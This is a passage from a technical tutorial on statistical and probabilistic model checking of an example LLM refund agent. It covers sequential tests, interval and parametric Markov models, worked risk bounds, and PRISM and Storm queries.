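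With both error rates at 5%, the limits are 1/19 and 19. If every run is clean, $R$ drops below 1/19 after 142 runs, and the test ends. Each failure requires about 25 more clean runs to offset it. If the first six runs all fail, the test rejects the agent.

Wald's approximations give an average of about 540 runs if the true rate is 3% and 460 if it is 5%. A test with the same error rates and a fixed number of runs would need about 1,000.

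The test has no error guarantee for rates between 3% and 5%, which Younes and Simmons call the indifference region. The fitted rate of 4.3% lies inside it. If that rate were correct, the test would take about 740 runs on average, then accept the agent about 28% of the time and reject it otherwise. Neither result would count as an error. A team that needs to distinguish 3.5% from 4.5% has to set a narrower region, and halving its width roughly quadruples the number of runs.

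Younes and Simmons also extended the test to cases where the verdict on a single run may be wrong. They needed this for requirements that contain another probabilistic requirement, but the same mathematics applies when a fallible judge, such as another language model, grades an agent's runs. Suppose the judge mislabels at most 1% of clean runs and at most 1% of failures. An agent with 97% clean runs might then appear to have 96.0%, and one with 95% might appear to have 95.05%. This shrinks the gap between them from two points to about one, and accepting the agent takes 288 runs labeled clean in a row instead of 142. If the judge mislabels 3% of clean runs, the two agents can look the same, and no number of runs will reliably separate them. The engineers should therefore measure the judge's error rate before they decide how many runs to do.

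### Runs that have not ended

The requirement $P_{\le 0.01}[F\,\mathit{wrong}]$ has no time limit. Once a run has paid a refund, we know whether it counts as wrong, but we can't yet classify a run that is still going after an hour. Younes and Simmons avoid this problem by allowing only properties with a time limit.

PRISM stops each simulated path after 10,000 steps by default and reports an error if any path is still undecided. This is not a problem for the refund agent, because an ambiguous ticket has only about a 3 in a million chance of lasting more than 20 rounds. But for the earlier loop that exits with probability 0.001 at each step, there is a better than even chance that at least one of 18,445 simulated runs will still be going after 10,000 steps.

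Discarding the unfinished runs could bias the estimate, since long runs may be the ones most likely to go wrong. It is safer to calculate the failure rate twice, counting the unfinished runs first as successes and then as failures. If 1,000 runs of the agent produce 40 wrong refunds and 10 unfinished runs, the fraction that would eventually fail lies between 4.0% and 5.0%, before any allowance for sampling error. It is better still to build the time limit into the scaffold, so that the engineers measure a time-limited property and the same limit applies in use.

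For a Markov model, a simulator can sometimes establish that a run will never leave a set of states. If every possible transition has probability at least $p_{\min}$ and a state has an exit, the chance of missing that exit in $n$ visits is at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. The smallest probability in the refund agent's table is 0.02, so 149 visits without an exit give 95% confidence that a state has none. With $p_{\min} = 0.001$, the same confidence requires 2,995 visits. This approach suits fitted models only, because nobody knows a value of $p_{\min}$ for a real language model and a real agent's full state almost never repeats.

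Unfinished runs also complicate estimates of cost. An average can depend mostly on a few extremely expensive runs that the sample misses. Budde and colleagues tested the textbook interval on a chain where a rare outcome dominates the average. With 500 runs, the nominal 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time. A limit on rounds also fixes this problem. With at most five rounds and two calls per round, the refund agent can use no more than ten calls in a run, so methods for bounded quantities apply. For a fixed number of runs, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the whole distribution of costs and gives an interval that is never wider than Hoeffding's and can be as little as half as wide.

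### Settling the free choices

The refund agent's MDP doesn't specify which kind of ticket arrives, so a simulator has to choose one before it can take a step. PRISM picks one uniformly at random and displays a warning. This gives the same 2.1% as mistakenly declaring the program a Markov chain.

With the real agent, the engineers settle the choice when they decide which tickets to test, even if they don't realize it. They can run one batch with only clear tickets and another with only ambiguous ones. These two schedulers are enough to find the worst case in the MDP, but they might not be for the real agent, because the guarantee that the worst scheduler needs no memory depends on the Markov assumption. A customer who starts out clear and then becomes unclear could conceivably do more harm than one who is unclear throughout.

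When there are too many schedulers to try them all, one can sample them. A common technique represents each scheduler by a single number. Whenever the simulation reaches a state with a choice, a hash function turns that number and the state into an action. The same number therefore always gives the same decisions, and the program does not need to store them. The program draws many numbers at random, simulates each scheduler, and keeps the one with the highest failure rate.

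The worst scheduler found gives a lower bound on the worst case, so the method is useful for finding problems but can't show that an agent is safe. With ten states and two actions in each, there are 1,024 schedulers. If only one of them is dangerous, 100 random draws have about a 9% chance of finding it. As Meggendorfer and colleagues point out, the estimate is close to the true worst case only if bad schedulers are common.

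Even the lower bound can be too high, because the highest of 100 noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 41,000 runs per scheduler, or 4.1 million in total, are enough to keep all 100 estimates within 0.01 of their true values with 95% confidence. That many runs is feasible when simulating a fitted model, but far too expensive when running the agent itself.

### Bounding the worst case from both sides

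Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, developed a method that also gives an upper bound on the failure probability of an MDP with unknown transition probabilities. The program simulates a batch of runs, counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state, and builds a model from cautious lower estimates of the transition probabilities. The estimates for one action add up to less than 1. The program gets a lower bound on the failure probability by assuming that the remaining probability never leads to failure, and an upper bound by assuming that it always does. In the next batch, it favors actions that look worst according to these bounds. It stops when the two bounds are close enough.

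Their small example has an action that leads to the target or to a dead end with equal probability. After five samples, of which one reached the target and four the dead end, the lower confidence bound on the probability of the dead end is 0.32, so the upper bound on the probability of reaching the target falls to 0.68. With 500 samples, the bounds on reaching the target are about 0.45 and 0.55. The best earlier method would have needed more than a billion steps before changing either bound.

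Besides samples, the method needs either a value for $p_{\min}$ or the number of possible next states for each action. Ashok and colleagues compared the two settings on 16 benchmark problems, with 30 minutes for each. Given only $p_{\min}$, the method brought the bounds within 0.1 of each other on six problems and made no progress on five. Given the number of next states, it brought them within 0.01 on 15 of the 16. For an agent scaffold, the code often shows how many next states are possible. In the refund agent, for example, *check* can lead only to *try* or *wrong*.

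The bounds cover every scheduler, including ones the program never simulated from start to finish, and they hold with a probability that the user chooses. But the system must be a Markov model over the chosen states, and the tester must be able to pick the actions or at least count on the environment to choose them fairly during testing. Ashok and colleagues note that an adversary could otherwise hide its best strategy until the sampling was over, and a hostile customer might do this. The method can also require many runs. The experiments used 10,000 per batch, which for the refund agent would take about 21,000 model calls before producing the first bounds. Smaller batches are possible, but their initial bounds are looser.

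### MultiVeStA and a language-model agent

Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, used MultiVeStA on a simulation with one language-model agent. The simulation was based on Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents of two groups live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbors belong to their own group. Ordinary agents compare group labels. The language-model agent instead read a sentence from each neighbor, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful", and called one of two tools to count that neighbor as similar or different. The rest of the simulation stayed the same.

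Blando and colleagues first tested four sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model, on short classification tasks at temperature zero. The two smallest made wrong calls or got stuck while generating an answer. The versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters passed every test, and the team used the 4-billion-parameter version because it was faster.

MultiVeStA estimated the fraction of agents satisfied with their neighbors at each of 60 steps, with a 95% confidence interval at most 0.1 wide. Twenty runs were enough for both versions of the simulation, with and without the language model. The analysis took about 2 seconds without the model and 8,917 seconds (about two and a half hours) with it. Almost all of the longer time was spent on the 61 model calls per run, which took about 7.3 seconds each. The results of the two versions were statistically indistinguishable.

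The connection is simple and should work for other agents. MultiVeStA treats the simulator as a black box and only needs to reset it with a new random seed, advance it by one step, and read a measured value. A scaffold with a test environment could support all three operations, although the seed may not control a hosted model's output.

However, the finding that the language model changed nothing is weak evidence. The grid has 400 cells and is about 80% full, so the language-model agent is one of roughly 320 agents. Even if it misjudged its neighbors every time, its own satisfaction would change the measured fraction by only 0.3 percentage points, which is too little to detect with an interval 10 points wide. It could still affect other agents by moving, but the experiment was poorly suited to detecting this.

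Twenty runs were also enough only because the measured quantity is an average over hundreds of agents and varies little between runs. A yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an agent pays a wrong refund, varies much more. The Clopper–Pearson method needs about 400 runs in the worst case to give an interval of the same width. At the speed of this experiment, 400 runs would take about 50 hours, and the 9,701 runs needed for an error of at most 0.01 would take about 50 days. Running simulations in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the number of model calls.

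## Interval models for uncertain probabilities

PRISM and Storm compute a worst-case risk of 4.3% that the refund agent issues a wrong refund. That figure is exact for the estimated probabilities, but it does not account for error in the estimates. For example, the check's 10% pass rate comes from only 50 tests, and the true rate could easily be 4% or 20%. An interval model gives each transition a range of probabilities, and the model checker computes a range for the risk.

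Parker separates two kinds of uncertainty. The first is randomness in the system itself, such as whether the language model proposes a wrong refund on a given run, and more testing doesn't remove it. The second is ignorance of the probabilities, which shrinks as test results accumulate. An ordinary Markov chain represents only the first kind, and putting intervals on its transition probabilities represents the second as well.

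### Intervals in place of numbers

An interval Markov chain gives each transition a lower and an upper bound. The probabilities out of a state form a row, which may take any values that lie within the bounds and add up to 1. An interval MDP does the same for each action. The permitted rows for action $a$ in state $s$ are

$$\Delta(s,a) = \Big\{\, p \;:\; \sum_{s'} p(s') = 1,\ \ \underline{P}(s,a,s') \le p(s') \le \overline{P}(s,a,s') \,\Big\}$$

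where $\underline{P}$ and $\overline{P}$ are the bounds. The lower bounds must add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, since otherwise no row fits.

Such a model represents infinitely many ordinary ones. To find the worst of them, analysts imagine an opponent, usually called nature, that picks a row from each set, while the scheduler still picks the actions. In the refund agent, the scheduler decides what kind of ticket arrives, and nature decides how often the language model and the check make mistakes on it, within the limits set by the tests.

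If every ticket is ambiguous, the agent has five transitions with uncertain probabilities. The engineers can compute a 99% confidence interval for each, and by the union bound all five intervals then contain the true probabilities with probability at least 95%.

| Transition | Test result | Hoeffding, 99% | Clopper–Pearson, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *try* to *check* | 40 of 200 | 0.085 to 0.315 | 0.133 to 0.282 |
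| *try* to *right* | 90 of 200 | 0.335 to 0.565 | 0.359 to 0.543 |
| *try* to *try* | 70 of 200 | 0.235 to 0.465 | 0.265 to 0.442 |
| *check* to *wrong* | 5 of 50 | 0 to 0.330 | 0.022 to 0.258 |
| *check* to *try* | 45 of 50 | 0.670 to 1 | 0.742 to 0.978 |

The two intervals for the check mirror each other, so four intervals would be enough. Using four would lower the final result by only about half a percentage point.

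### Robust value iteration

Ordinary value iteration needs one extra step to handle intervals. Before updating a state, it finds the permitted row that is worst for the current values. For the probability of a bad outcome, the equation for a state that is not yet final is

$$x_s = \max_{a}\ \max_{p \in \Delta(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\, x_{s'}$$

Both maxima raise the computed probability of the bad outcome. If a controller chose the actions to try to reach a good outcome, the inner maximum would become a minimum, as in Parker's version.

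The inner maximum ranges over infinitely many rows, but it is enough to check the corners of the set. A corner is a permitted row that is not a mixture of two other permitted rows, and at most one of its probabilities lies strictly between its bounds. The Hoeffding intervals for *try* form a hexagon with six corners. Checking every corner quickly becomes impractical for larger rows. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, describe a family of rows in which the set for a state with 21 successors has about 3.9 million corners.

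Sorting avoids this. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, in *Model-Checking Markov Chains in the Presence of Uncertainties* (2006), prove that the following steps always produce a worst row:

1. Sort the successors by their current value, with the worst first.
2. Give every successor its lower bound.
3. Hand out the remaining probability in sorted order, raising each successor to its upper bound before moving to the next, until the row adds up to 1.

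In the refund agent, a run can go from *check* to *wrong*, which has value 1, or back to *try*, which has a lower value. The Hoeffding intervals give these transitions lower bounds of 0 and 0.670, which leaves a probability of 0.330 to assign. All of it goes to *wrong* because that state has the higher value, so under this assignment the check passes 33% of wrong proposals.

From *try*, the order is *check*, *try*, *right*, because a wrong proposal that has reached the check is more likely to end in a wrong refund than a fresh attempt is, and a right refund has value 0. The lower bounds add up to 0.655, which leaves 0.345 to assign. Raising *check* to its upper bound of 0.315 uses 0.230 of this. The remaining 0.115 goes to *try*, which ends at 0.350, and *right* stays at its lower bound of 0.335.

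The order is the same in every later update, so the rows stay the same too. The value of *try* goes through 0, 0.104, 0.140, 0.175 and 0.195 in the first five updates. Its limit solves

$$x = 0.315\,(0.330 + 0.670x) + 0.350x$$

which gives $x = 0.237$. In a larger model, the order of the successors can change as their values change, so the algorithm sorts them again in each update. Sorting is cheap, and an interval model therefore costs little more to solve than an ordinary one of the same size.

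### The range for the refund agent

The worst case of 4.3% becomes an upper end of 23.7%. For the lower end, nature picks the value most favorable to the shop, at which the check passes no wrong proposals and the risk is 0. The range from 0 to 23.7% accurately reflects the uncertainty left after 50 tests of the check, but it isn't much help to anyone deciding whether to deploy the agent.

Better intervals and more tests both narrow the range. The table assumes that the larger tests would give the same proportions as the smaller ones.

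| Calls on ambiguous tickets | Calls to the check | Intervals | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | Hoeffding | 0 | 23.7% |
| 200 | 50 | Clopper–Pearson | 0.5% | 16.9% |
| 2,000 | 500 | Hoeffding | 0.9% | 9.0% |
| 2,000 | 500 | Clopper–Pearson | 2.5% | 6.9% |

Switching to Clopper–Pearson intervals lowers the upper end by seven percentage points without new model calls. With these intervals, the engineers would need about a hundred times as many tests as they originally ran to bring the upper end just under 5%.

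The model can also be used to compare the value of additional tests. Running ten times as many tests of the check alone takes 450 extra calls and lowers the Clopper–Pearson upper end from 16.9% to 9.9%. Making ten times as many calls on ambiguous tickets alone takes 1,800 extra calls and lowers it only to 12.1%. In practice, more tests of the check also require more calls on ambiguous tickets, because the check should be tested on the language model's own mistakes. At one wrong proposal for every five ambiguous tickets, collecting 450 new wrong proposals takes about 2,250 calls.

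The upper end is pessimistic because it assumes that the language model proposes wrong refunds as often as the tests allow, finds right ones as rarely as they allow, and faces the laxest check they allow. All three are unlikely to be true together. If the engineers instead draw the probabilities from their posterior distributions and solve the chain for each draw, about 95% of the results fall between 2% and 10%.

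Testing the whole agent can also give a tighter bound for the same money. The 250 calls behind the first two rows of the table cost about as much as 98 complete runs on ambiguous tickets. If 4 of those runs ended in a wrong refund, the upper limit of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the risk would be only about 10%. The interval model is worth using when the engineers want to reuse the tests for other questions, such as the effect of a round limit or a stricter check, or when they can't run the whole agent safely.

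### What the guarantee covers

The engineers can say with 95% confidence that the true risk on ambiguous tickets is at most 23.7%. With probability at least 95%, the tests produce intervals that contain all the true probabilities. When they do, the true chain is one that nature could have picked, so its risk can't exceed the 23.7% worst case. Parker calls this a probably approximately correct guarantee for the whole model.

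The guarantee doesn't mean that 23.7% is a likely value, and the range gives no clue about which values inside it are more plausible.

Extending the claim to the MDP, which also includes clear tickets, requires seven intervals. Each interval then needs a confidence level of about 99.3%, and the upper end rises to 24.5%.

The guarantee also assumes that all calls in a state share one probability and that the tests sampled them fairly. If the check becomes laxer after two failed attempts but the model uses one state for all rounds, the interval describes an average over early and late rounds, and the true risk can lie above the upper end. More testing with the same states would not reveal this.

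Interval probabilities can leave a requirement undecided. With Clopper–Pearson intervals, the risk lies between 0.5% and 16.9%, so some chains allowed by the intervals meet a 5% limit and others exceed it. Sen and colleagues point out that an interval model can therefore fail to satisfy a formula without satisfying its negation. Such a result is neither a pass nor a fail, and it calls for more tests.

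### Probabilities that stay fixed or change

The probabilities in an interval model could be chosen in two ways. Every row of transition probabilities could be chosen once, before the run starts, and stay fixed. Alternatively, a new row could be chosen each time the run visits a state, perhaps depending on everything that has happened so far.

Both readings are older than the model-checking algorithms. According to Sen and colleagues, Jonsson and Larsen used the fixed reading in 1991, and Kozine and Utkin, who developed interval chains independently, used the changing one in 2002. Sen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network whose message loss rate may depend on the installed cable, which is fixed, or on conditions that vary from moment to moment.

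The fixed reading suits sampling error, because the check's true pass rate for wrong proposals is unknown to the engineers but stays the same from round to round. The changing reading applies when the rate itself shifts between rounds, for example because a provider updates its model without notice or the prompt grows.

Volk and colleagues note that the two readings give the same answer for reachability without a step limit, the most common question in safety analysis, and for expected rewards. In both cases, nature can reach its worst result by picking the same row at every visit, so being able to change rows doesn't make the result any worse. The 23.7% therefore also holds if the check's pass rate changes between rounds, as long as it stays within its interval. The tests only partly support that condition, because they bound an average. A check that passes 5% of wrong proposals in the first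 round and 40% in the third could average 10% and still leave the interval.

With a step limit, the worst row can depend on how many steps remain, in which case nature may do better by changing rows between steps. In the refund agent, the worst row stays the same because the order *check*, *try*, *right* is the same however many steps remain.

The readings can also differ for formulas with two or more probability operators. Consider the statement "either the check passes at most 20% of wrong proposals, or it passes at least 20%", written in PCTL for the state *check* as

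$$P_{\le 0.2}[X\,\mathit{wrong}]\ \vee\ P_{\ge 0.2}[X\,\mathit{wrong}]$$

Any chain with a fixed pass rate satisfies the formula. Under the reading that lets the rate change, the checker tests each half of the formula separately against every allowed rate. When the rate can be anywhere from 0 to 0.330, both halves fail, so the whole formula fails. Engineers rarely write such a formula on purpose, but a requirement like "either the check is strict or a person sees most tickets" has the same form.

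PCTL is also much harder to check in general under the fixed reading. Sen and colleagues prove that the problem is both NP-hard and co-NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. It is hard because a single set of probabilities has to be consistent across the whole formula. For the changing reading, they turn each corner into an action of an ordinary MDP. This MDP can be exponentially large, but they show that the problem can still be solved in polynomial memory.

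*Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* (Puggelli, Li and colleagues, 2013) then showed that models can be checked efficiently under the changing reading, where nature may choose new transition probabilities at each step. The method expresses nature's choices as convex optimization problems, which avoids listing the corners of the sets of allowed probabilities. For PCTL without step limits, its running time is polynomial in the size of the model and the formula. A step limit multiplies the time by the number of steps, because the transition matrix may change at each step and so can't simply be raised to a power.

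Their result also covers shapes other than intervals. A likelihood region, for example, contains every row under which the observed counts would have been reasonably probable. It excludes some combinations that intervals allow, such as extreme probabilities for two outcomes in the same row. Puggelli and colleagues cite a portfolio study in which the interval model led to investing all the money in one asset, while an ellipsoidal region led to spreading it over several.

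A likelihood region for the *try* row would lower the refund agent's Clopper–Pearson upper end only from 16.9% to roughly 16%, because most of the pessimism comes from combining the worst values of *try* and *check*, which are separate rows. The efficient methods assume that each row can vary independently of the others, which Puggelli and colleagues call rectangular uncertainty. This assumption is harmless when the rows come from separate tests, but it is too pessimistic when several rows depend on one shared parameter. Parametric models handle that case.

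### Intervals that include zero

The check's Hoeffding interval runs from 0 to 0.330, so nature can set the pass rate to exactly 0, which removes the transition from *check* to *wrong*. If the interval started at 0.001, the transition would always be present.

Many algorithms begin by searching the graph of possible transitions, and they rely on that graph staying the same. Puggelli and colleagues explicitly assume that a transition with probability zero in one permitted row has probability zero in all of them. The check's interval breaks this condition because it includes both zero and positive probabilities.

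Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if every transition either has a lower bound above zero or is impossible, and unstable otherwise. They study unstable interval MDPs under requirements on endless behavior, including any that linear temporal logic can express, such as "the agent returns to its idle state infinitely often".

A checker translates such a requirement into an automaton, a small machine that reads the run and tracks whether the requirement is being met. The most compact automata sometimes have to guess how the run will continue. For ordinary MDPs, the checker can use good-for-MDPs automata, whose guesses don't distort the computed probability because the only uncertainty ahead is random. Bahmani and colleagues show that these automata also work for stable interval MDPs. In unstable ones, nature can respond to a guess by removing transitions, so the checker needs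 good-for-games automata, whose guesses give the correct result even against an opponent.

A standard shortcut, maximizing the chance of reaching a state from which winning is certain, can fail on an unstable model. In one example, a player can choose action *b*, which wins for good with probability 1/3 and otherwise loses for good, or action *a*, after which nature may keep sending the run back to the same state. Going back forever counts as a win because the requirement is only that the run keep visiting a certain kind of state, so always choosing *a* guarantees a win with probability at least 2/3. The shortcut would choose *b*, which wins with only half the achievable probability.

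The refund requirement is simpler, because paying a wrong refund is a single event. Nature maximizes its probability by setting the pass rate to the upper end of the interval, 0.330, so the lower end of 0 has no effect on the 23.7%. To maximize the expected number of model calls, nature instead sets the pass rate to 0, so that every wrong proposal leads to another round. The worst-case expectation is then about 3.9 calls, compared with 2.55 for the estimated probabilities. The two worst cases can't both be true of the same agent, because they require different pass rates.

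An interval that starts at zero can also make the expected running time infinite. Suppose an agent waits for a customer's reply, and the model allows any chance of a reply from 0 to 0.05 at each step. Nature can then choose 0, and the run waits forever.

Whether a model is stable depends partly on the statistical method. The lower Clopper–Pearson limit is above zero whenever the outcome has occurred at least once in the tests, while the lower Hoeffding limit can be zero even after many occurrences. The refund agent's model is stable with Clopper–Pearson intervals.

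Bahmani and colleagues argue that models learned from data are naturally stable, because each observed transition gets a positive probability. This is risky for safety analysis, because the model leaves out any transition that the tests missed, such as a wrong proposal that never occurred in 200 calls. An interval that starts at zero keeps such transitions in the model but makes the model unstable.

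The paper tests two algorithms on models of a drone and a spacecraft, with up to 7,200 states and 14.9 million transitions, after checking that every model is stable. The first is a form of interval iteration that slightly shrinks the upper sequence in each update to keep it from getting stuck. The second repeatedly improves nature's choices and is exact apart from rounding. On a model with 1,600 states, it converged after about five rounds. Neither algorithm covers unstable models, for which the paper proposes a reduction to a two-player game that can be exponentially larger.

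### Entering intervals in PRISM and Storm

In PRISM, an interval goes wherever a probability would go, as PRISM's *Uncertain Models*, a page of the tool's manual, explains. The refund agent with 99% Hoeffding intervals needs three new commands:

```
[clear]     s=0 -> [0.3072,0.4528]:(s'=0) + [0.0001,0.0928]:(s'=1)
                 + [0.5272,0.6728]:(s'=2);
[ambiguous] s=0 -> [0.2349,0.4651]:(s'=0) + [0.0849,0.3151]:(s'=1)
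                 + [0.3349,0.5651]:(s'=2);
[check]     s=1 -> [0.6698,1]:(s'=0) + [0.0001,0.3302]:(s'=3);
```

Two lower bounds that should be 0 are written as 0.0001. This keeps the graph of possible transitions fixed, as the efficient algorithms assume, and doesn't change the upper end. The bounds may also contain constants, so an engineer can make the half-width of the intervals a constant and see how the answer changes as the intervals narrow.

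When two modules take a step together, PRISM treats their intervals as independent and multiplies them. A scaffold that makes two model calls in parallel could be modelled this way, but the result would be misleading if a single server problem tends to disrupt both calls.

A PRISM query on an interval MDP must specify `max` or `min` twice, first for the scheduler and then for nature.

| Query for `F "wrong"` | Tickets | Probabilities | Result |
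|---|---|---|---|
| `Pmaxmax=?` | worst | worst | 23.7% |
| `Pmaxmin=?` | worst | best | about 0 |
| `Pminmax=?` | best | worst | 5.5% |
| `Pminmin=?` | best | best | about 0 |

A safety analysis needs the query in the first row. The query in the third row would be right if the scaffold made the scheduler's choices, such as whether to send a ticket to a person, because it gives the lowest risk the scaffold could guarantee. An interval Markov chain has no scheduler, so `Pmax=?` and `Pmin=?` are enough.

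In Storm's Python library Stormvogel, the user replaces each number with an `Interval` object, and a separate function checks the resulting model. In Storm's cooperative setting, nature helps the scheduler reach its goal, and in the robust setting it works against the scheduler.

The engineers need the cooperative setting to find the worst-case probability of a wrong refund, although "robust" sounds like the safer choice. In the query `Pmax=? [ F "wrong" ]`, the scheduler maximizes the probability of a wrong refund. In the robust setting, nature minimizes that probability, and the result for the refund agent is about 0. In the cooperative setting, nature maximizes it too, and the result is 23.7%. The minimum probability of a right refund also requires the cooperative setting, because the scheduler and nature must both minimize it. The result is 76.3%, which is 1 minus 23.7% because every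 run eventually ends.

In the board game Orchard, Volk and colleagues replaced the probability of 1/6 for each face of the die with an interval from 5/36 to 7/36. The best strategy's winning probability falls from 0.6314 to 0.4315 if the probabilities within the intervals are chosen to hurt the players, and rises to 0.7961 if they are chosen to help. An error of less than three percentage points in the probability of each face can change the winning probability by up to twenty points, because the players roll more than twenty times in a typical game. A long agent run with many model calls could be just as sensitive.

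### Tightening the intervals as tests accumulate

Parker describes learning interval models from existing logs or while the system runs, and cites 2022 work by Suilen and colleagues. In both cases, engineers add the new counts, recompute the intervals and solve the model again.

As with sampled runs, the stated confidence no longer holds if the engineers check the range after every batch and stop as soon as the upper end is low enough.

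One remedy is to plan the number of looks in advance and divide the allowed error among them. With four planned looks, each of the five intervals gets an error of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 at each look. The Hoeffding intervals become about 12% wider, and after ten times the original number of tests the upper end is 9.7% instead of 9.0%. This small increase in width is worth accepting to be able to stop early.

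The engineers may also keep the overlap of all the intervals they have computed for a transition, because the error budget covers all of them at once. If two intervals for the same transition don't overlap, the probability has very likely changed between the batches, perhaps because the provider replaced the language model. The engineers should then discard the old tests.

### Interval models and real agents

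The refund agent is a made-up example, and the other interval models discussed here describe a drone, a spacecraft and a board game. The models that researchers have fitted to recorded runs of language-model agents, such as those in PROBGUARD, TriCEGAR and *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, give each transition a single estimated probability rather than an interval.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* comes closest to an interval model, because it also reports an interval for individual transitions. PRISM or Storm could use those intervals directly, but each has 95% confidence only on its own, so a joint guarantee would need wider ones. Some are already wide, such as the one for the ReAct agent's transition from "wait" to success, where the upper bound is more than twenty times the lower bound. For a chain fitted to a few hundred runs, an interval model may well give a range too broad to decide anything.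 Engineers would then know how little the runs had established, which the single number did not show.

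## Parametric models and results as formulas

A parametric model represents each uncertain probability as a variable, whereas an interval model uses a range. The model checker returns a formula in those variables instead of a number. Engineers can then substitute new estimates into the formula, or solve it for the value they need, without running the checker again.

Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, define a parametric Markov chain as one whose transition probabilities are polynomials, such as $x$ or $1-xy$, in a set of unknowns. Assigning a suitable number to every unknown produces an ordinary Markov chain.

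For the refund agent on ambiguous tickets, three letters are enough. Let $p$ be the probability that the language model proposes a wrong refund, $q$ the probability that it proposes a right one, and $m$ the probability that the check passes a wrong proposal. In the PRISM language, the letters are constants without values:

```
const double p;  const double q;  const double m;

[ambiguous] s=0 -> (1-p-q):(s'=0) + p:(s'=1) + q:(s'=2);
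[check]     s=1 -> (1-m):(s'=0) + m:(s'=3);
```

### State elimination

PRISM and several other tools find the formula by state elimination. They remove one state at a time and adjust the remaining transitions so that the probability of reaching the target stays the same.

In the refund agent, *check* can go first. A run enters it from *try* with probability $p$, then moves to *wrong* with probability $m$ or back to *try* with probability $1-m$. Shortcuts can replace both routes. *Try* gets a direct transition to *wrong* with probability $pm$, and its probability of returning to itself rises by $p(1-m)$. That return probability is now

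$$(1-p-q) + p(1-m) = 1 - q - pm.$$

The loop at *try* only delays the outcome, so the tool can delete it and divide the other transitions by the probability of leaving, which is $pm + q$. One step then leads from *try* to *wrong*, and its probability is the answer:

$$f = \frac{pm}{pm + q}$$

With the estimates $p = 0.20$, $m = 0.10$ and $q = 0.45$, this is 0.02/0.47, or 4.3%, as before. The formula also shows that the odds of a wrong refund against a right one are $pm$ to $q$, so the retry rate affects these odds only through its effect on $p$ and $q$. The same steps give the expected number of model calls, $(1+p)/(pm+q)$, which is 2.55.

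In *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the method to Daws, who in 2004 adapted a textbook procedure for turning a finite automaton into a regular expression.

The formula holds only while $pm + q$ is above zero. Suppose the language model never finds the right refund, so $q = 0$. If the check passes no wrong proposals, the agent never pays a wrong refund, but if it passes even one in a million, the agent eventually pays one with probability 1. The risk therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as $m$ is above zero. Most parametric methods avoid such jumps by requiring that no transition appear or vanish as the parameters vary.

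### Sensitivity, targets and new model versions

The derivatives of the formula measure how strongly each probability affects the risk:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial m} = \frac{pq}{(pm+q)^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial p} = \frac{mq}{(pm+q)^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial q} = \frac{-pm}{(pm+q)^2}$$

The table lists each derivative multiplied by the standard error of the matching estimate, which shows how much of the uncertainty in the 4.3% comes from each test.

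| Probability | Estimate | Derivative | Standard error | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m$, check passes a wrong proposal | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.042 | 1.7 points |
| $p$, wrong proposal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.028 | 0.6 points |
| $q$, right refund | 0.45 | −0.09 | 0.035 | 0.3 points |

The check's pass rate $m$ matters most. Lowering it by one percentage point reduces the risk by 0.41 points, twice as much as lowering $p$ by one point, and it is also based on the fewest tests.

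But this ranking compares changes of one percentage point, which is a tenth of $m$ and only a twentieth of $p$. Since $p$ and $m$ enter the formula only as a product, halving either one lowers the risk by the same amount. If halving the language model's mistakes is as easy as halving the check's, an engineer has no reason to prefer improving the check.

The formula also runs backwards. To bring the risk on ambiguous tickets down to 1%, the check needs

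$$m \le \frac{0.01\,q}{0.99\,p} \approx 0.023,$$

so it may pass about one wrong proposal in 44, where it now passes one in ten. Stricter checking would cost little, since the expected number of calls rises only from 2.55 to 2.64. Proving that a new check is this strict would cost more. Even if it passed no wrong proposals at all, the engineers would need 131 of them to claim 95% confidence, and collecting 131 takes about 650 calls on ambiguous tickets.

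When the language model is updated, the engineers only have to put new numbers into the formula. If the next version makes 24 wrong proposals and finds 110 right refunds in 200 calls, and the check passes 15% of its wrong proposals, the risk is 0.018/0.568, or 3.2%. The new version makes fewer mistakes, but the check catches a smaller share of them. The formula stays valid as long as the scaffold keeps the same steps. If the engineers add a second check or a new tool, they have to derive a new formula.

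Each formula also holds for only one scheduler. Clear tickets have the same formula with their own $p$ and $q$, and the worst case is the larger of the two results. Because both kinds of ticket share the check, the kind with the larger $p/q$ is worse for every value of $m$. In larger models, the worst scheduler usually changes from one region of parameter values to another. Chi and colleagues describe a cloud service that can repair a failed request locally or move it to a backup. Which action is more likely to succeed depends on the probability that a local repair works, so the best achievable probability follows one formula for some values of that parameter and a second formula for the others.

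### One unknown in several places

Suppose the scaffold asks the language model the same yes-or-no question twice, in separate calls. It promises the customer a refund if the first answer is yes, and pays the refund if the second answer is yes. The bad event is a yes followed by a no, because the customer is then promised a refund that is not paid. If each call returns yes with probability $x$, the probability of the bad event is $x(1-x)$.

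If the tests show only that $x$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the maximum of $x(1-x)$ is 0.25, at $x = 0.5$. An interval model gives 0.49 because nature can set both the first call's chance of yes and the second call's chance of no to 0.7, although both calls go to the same model with the same prompt. Fixing the probabilities for the whole run doesn't help, because nature still chooses the two rows separately. A parametric model avoids this by using the same $x$ for both calls.

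The refund agent has the same problem once its check becomes more realistic. A real check sometimes rejects right refunds, and a stricter one rejects more of them. Suppose that at strictness setting $x$, the check passes right proposals with probability $x$ and wrong ones with probability $0.1x$. The risk is then

$$\frac{0.1\,p\,x}{0.1\,p\,x + q\,x},$$

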